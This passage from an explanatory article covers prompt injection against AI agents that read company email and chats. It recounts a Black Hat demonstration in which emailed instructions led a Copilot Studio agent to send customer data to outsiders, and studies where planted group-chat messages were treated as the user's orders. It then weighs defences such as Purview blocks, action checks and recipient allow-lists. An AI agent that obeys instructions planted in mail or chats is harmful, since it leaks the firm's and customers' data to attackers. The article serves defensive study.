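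In August 2025, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated this kind of attack at the Black Hat conference. They built a customer-service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and emailed instructions to the mailbox it monitored. The agent sent customer data back to them. It is unclear whether it used its own identity or the account of the person who had connected the mailbox. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that letting an agent answer a public address is dangerous, but it does not show a weakness in Entra Agent ID.

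How much risk the new address adds depends on what the assistant read before. If it already reads all of Ana's mail, outsiders can already reach it through her address, and a second address gives them another way to do so. If the firm lets the assistant read only its own mailbox, the risk could fall. A mail-flow rule could reject outside mail to that mailbox unless it comes from an approved supplier. Ana's address cannot have such a strict rule because new suppliers need to be able to write to her.

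This rule would not have stopped the email in the example, which came from an approved supplier. Colleagues could also accidentally let planted text in. According to Microsoft, any user can forward an email to an agent that has its own account, and the agent may refer to it later when answering someone else. Planted instructions could therefore stay in the mailbox until an unrelated question leads the agent to read them.

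An agent with its own account can also take part in chats, which may be a more dangerous route for attacks than email. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, all 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with every model. The attackers only needed to be in the same group as the agent. The team traced the result to OpenClaw's software, which passed group messages to the model as though its user had written them, but labelled emails and web pages as content fetched by a tool. Other agents may handle chats better. A firm can test this by having someone without authority over the agent give it a harmless order in a shared chat.

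### Agents the firm doesn't know about

Giving Ana's official assistant its own account does not prevent her from connecting another assistant to her mailbox. She might do this because the official one cannot write to new suppliers or because she already uses the other one at home. The second assistant would send email as Ana, and the rules for agent accounts would not apply to it.

Wu and colleagues tested 63 applications and found that 57 could carry out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. Someone can also run an agent such as OpenClaw on a private server, where the firm's administrators cannot access its settings or records.

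The firm can close the easiest route by requiring an administrator to approve any new application that requests access to mail. This should catch software that requests permission through Entra to read or send mail. Administrators can also check existing consents for mail applications that nobody has registered as agents. But the requirement doesn't affect an agent that operates Ana's browser. Ana could also forward her work mail to a private account and let an assistant read it there, unless the firm blocks forwarding.

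A firm can't easily tell how common such agents are, because the ones that matter most are missing from its records. Checking which software runs on employees' computers and asking employees about it would help. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if the firm offers an approved assistant that does what they need.

### Measures that act on the planted text or the data

Ordinary mail filters are a weak defence against planted instructions. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their emails through four widely downloaded spam and phishing detectors, and each detector flagged between 6 and 11. The attackers wrote the emails to mislead a language model rather than a person, so the emails contained little of what such detectors look for.

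The Purview rule that stops Copilot from using outside email is a more direct defence. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that the block also covers mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so Copilot may suddenly give different answers to the same question. Purview treats a message as external if the sender's domain is not on the tenant's list of domains, so for a company with several tenants, the rule would also block mail from sister companies.

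An administrator can limit the block to certain accounts, so Ana's firm could protect its directors and leave out the purchasing department. The block applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, so the firm should not expect it to protect an assistant made by another company.

Purview can also stop Copilot from using files with a particular sensitivity label. If the firm labels its price list, Copilot cannot read the file and so cannot leak it by email, through an image or in a shared folder. Ana would have to look up the prices herself.

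For other agents, the developer has to build the protection into the software that runs the model. Telling the model to be careful doesn't help much. In Wu and colleagues' tests, four general defences of this kind, which changed or marked the text the model received, left the attack success rate at 71 to 73 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent without any defence. Checks on the model's actions did better. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given task, reduced the rate to about 27 per cent.

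Wu and colleagues built a prototype defense, EmailStateGuard, and their attack succeeded in none of 480 trials against it. When an email makes a claim about the state of the mailbox, the prototype checks the claim with the mail service before the agent acts on it. It then checks whether the proposed action and recipient fit the user's task. They designed the prototype against their own attack, so a different kind of deception might work better.

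Zhao and colleagues also reduced attacks to zero, by filtering the text that reaches the model and checking each proposed action before it runs. Their software allows an action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In a separate test of ordinary work, it blocked or held only 9 of 899 actions, so it would rarely have interrupted the user. They tuned its rules to their own tests and tried it with only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and they warn against treating the result as general protection.

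| Measure | What it would probably miss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purview block on external email | Planted text in files or in colleagues' messages, and agents other than Copilot | In public preview in July 2026, with general release planned for late January 2027 |
| Purview block on labelled files | Prices that appear in unlabelled files or emails | Microsoft introduced it before the block on external email |
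| EmailStateGuard | Attacks that don't depend on false claims about the mailbox | Research prototype |
| Zhao and colleagues' action checks | Attacks that their rules don't anticipate | Research software, tested with one model |

A firm that builds its own assistant could add a simpler check, using ordinary code that accepts a recipient's address only from Ana's request or her contacts. Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information and authority supports this design, because the supplier's email could still influence what the assistant writes but could not determine who receives it. The check would keep the price list from going to the outsider's address, but it would not stop a reply to an approved supplier whose mailbox an attacker controls, so Ana should still approve any message that contains prices.
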